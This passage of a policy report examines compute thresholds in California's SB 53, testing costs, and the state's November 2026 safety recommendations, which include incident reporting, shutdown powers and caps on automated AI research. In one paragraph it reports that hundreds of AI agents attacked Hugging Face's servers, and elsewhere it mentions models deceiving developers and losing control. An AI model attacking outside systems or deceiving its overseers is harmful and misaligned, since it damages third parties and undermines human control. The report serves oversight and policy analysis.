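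Some companies have argued in submissions to governments that regulators should drop compute and test capability directly, as Executive Order 14409 now does. Capability is closer to what the rules are about, but there are three standard objections. Tests come late, when a developer could already be using the finished model internally or its weights could have been stolen. They also cost more than adding up chip-hours. Finally, weak elicitation can hide an ability, so it is risky to let a low score exempt a model from all further scrutiny.

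Relying on tests alone also poses a practical difficulty, because a regulator needs some way to decide which models to test. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 20 are dangerous, and a thorough test costs $1 million and detects 90% of dangerous models. A compute filter selects 60 models, including 18 of the dangerous ones. Testing those 60 costs $60 million and finds about 16 dangerous models. Testing the other 940 would find about two more, at a cost of more than $500 million for each one found.

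That calculation depends on how many of the dangerous models the filter catches. If better methods let more developers build such models cheaply, so that the same filter catches only 10 of the 20, testing the 60 models finds nine and misses eleven. Testing all the others would then cost about $100 million for each dangerous model found. This is still expensive, but a regulator could reduce the cost by using other evidence, such as public scores, to choose which smaller models to test. The European system allows this, but SB 53 does not, because a dangerous model below its threshold would stay outside the law even if it were found.

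Heim and Koessler's argument therefore supports a compute threshold that can be extended to dangerous models below it better than it supports California's version. It also gives no reason to refuse to reduce duties for models above the threshold. If the threshold exists to find models worth testing, a thorough test that finds no danger should be able to reduce a provider's duties.

### What changed in 2026

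Lowering SB 53's 10^26 compute threshold would not have brought the year's most prominent AI incident within the law's mandatory reporting rules. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a state hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. That reporting threshold concerns harm. Broadly, a developer has to report an incident if it involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

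Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that SB 53's compute threshold for frontier models excludes most of a leading developer's releases for the year. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if any of its models exceeded the threshold, which seems likely for its largest ones. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so the company could release a very capable model below the threshold without having to publish a report on it.

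Anthropic has proposed that rules cover large developers' models from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. This would close much of the gap without adding duties for small companies. It would also roughly offset the drift since SB 53 became law, which reaches tenfold in about 15 to 25 months at the rates used earlier. The new threshold would also drift and need regular updates. The proposal may add little burden for Anthropic and its main competitors, since models of that size already fall under the European presumption if the companies offer them in the EU.

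A lower threshold would also make outside estimates more useful. Suppose an analyst estimates that a model was trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, to within a factor of 3. The range is then 2.3 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26, so if it is right, the model is over 10^25 but may or may not be over 10^26. Regulators would need fewer audits of leading models because fewer would be close to the threshold. Disputes would shift to smaller models, where the uncertainty is just as large but a revenue test would exclude many of the developers.

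*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, says California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, among other design choices. It warns that, in making that choice, lawmakers who act too early may lock in an ineffective rule, but if they wait for good evidence, serious harm may come first. The report proposes letting companies design their own safeguards while requiring them to disclose evidence that the government can verify. Under such a system, setting the threshold too high would also deprive the state of the evidence it needs to discover the mistake.

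### California's November recommendations

In September 2026, two years after the veto, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The state published the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the announcement, describes proposals for state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

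These proposals would give measurements a much larger role than they have in SB 53. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin explains that independent evaluators would get full access to the people and information they need, and that the state would see their findings without redactions. Companies would have to prove that they comply, so uncertainty would count against them, as it does under the European presumption. But under these proposals, if a company couldn't prove compliance, a court could stop it from developing further models until it did.

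It is less clear which developers would have these duties. In the announcement, the governor promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", while Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier company. The legislature will have to set a threshold, and it could again use compute, revenue or both. The choice of threshold matters more when the duties are stronger, because a wrongly included company would face continuous outside evaluation instead of a few disclosure requirements. Stronger duties also strengthen the case for exempting a model on the basis of a thorough capability test, an option that SB 53 did not need.

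The recommendations would require developers to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Incidents are useful evidence because they reveal what a model did outside a test, without anyone having to choose the right tasks or prompts. This evidence arrives after the fact, so it is better for correcting a threshold than for replacing one.

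Companies would also report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. That share is separate from a model's training compute. A company could stay under 10^26 operations on every model it released while using most of its chips for automated research, and neither SB 53 nor the European presumption would cover that use.

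Measuring the share raises the accounting problem again, and Wiblin says the law would need a definition of AI research that companies can't evade by relabeling their work. Unlike a limit on FLOP, a cap on the share would also let a company that doubled its total compute double its automated research and still report the same percentage.

None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December. To bring the rules into force before January 2028, lawmakers would need either a two-thirds majority for an urgency measure or a special session. A law passed in a special session takes effect about three months after the session ends. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed the recommendations on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin notes that Becerra didn't mention the cap on automated research.
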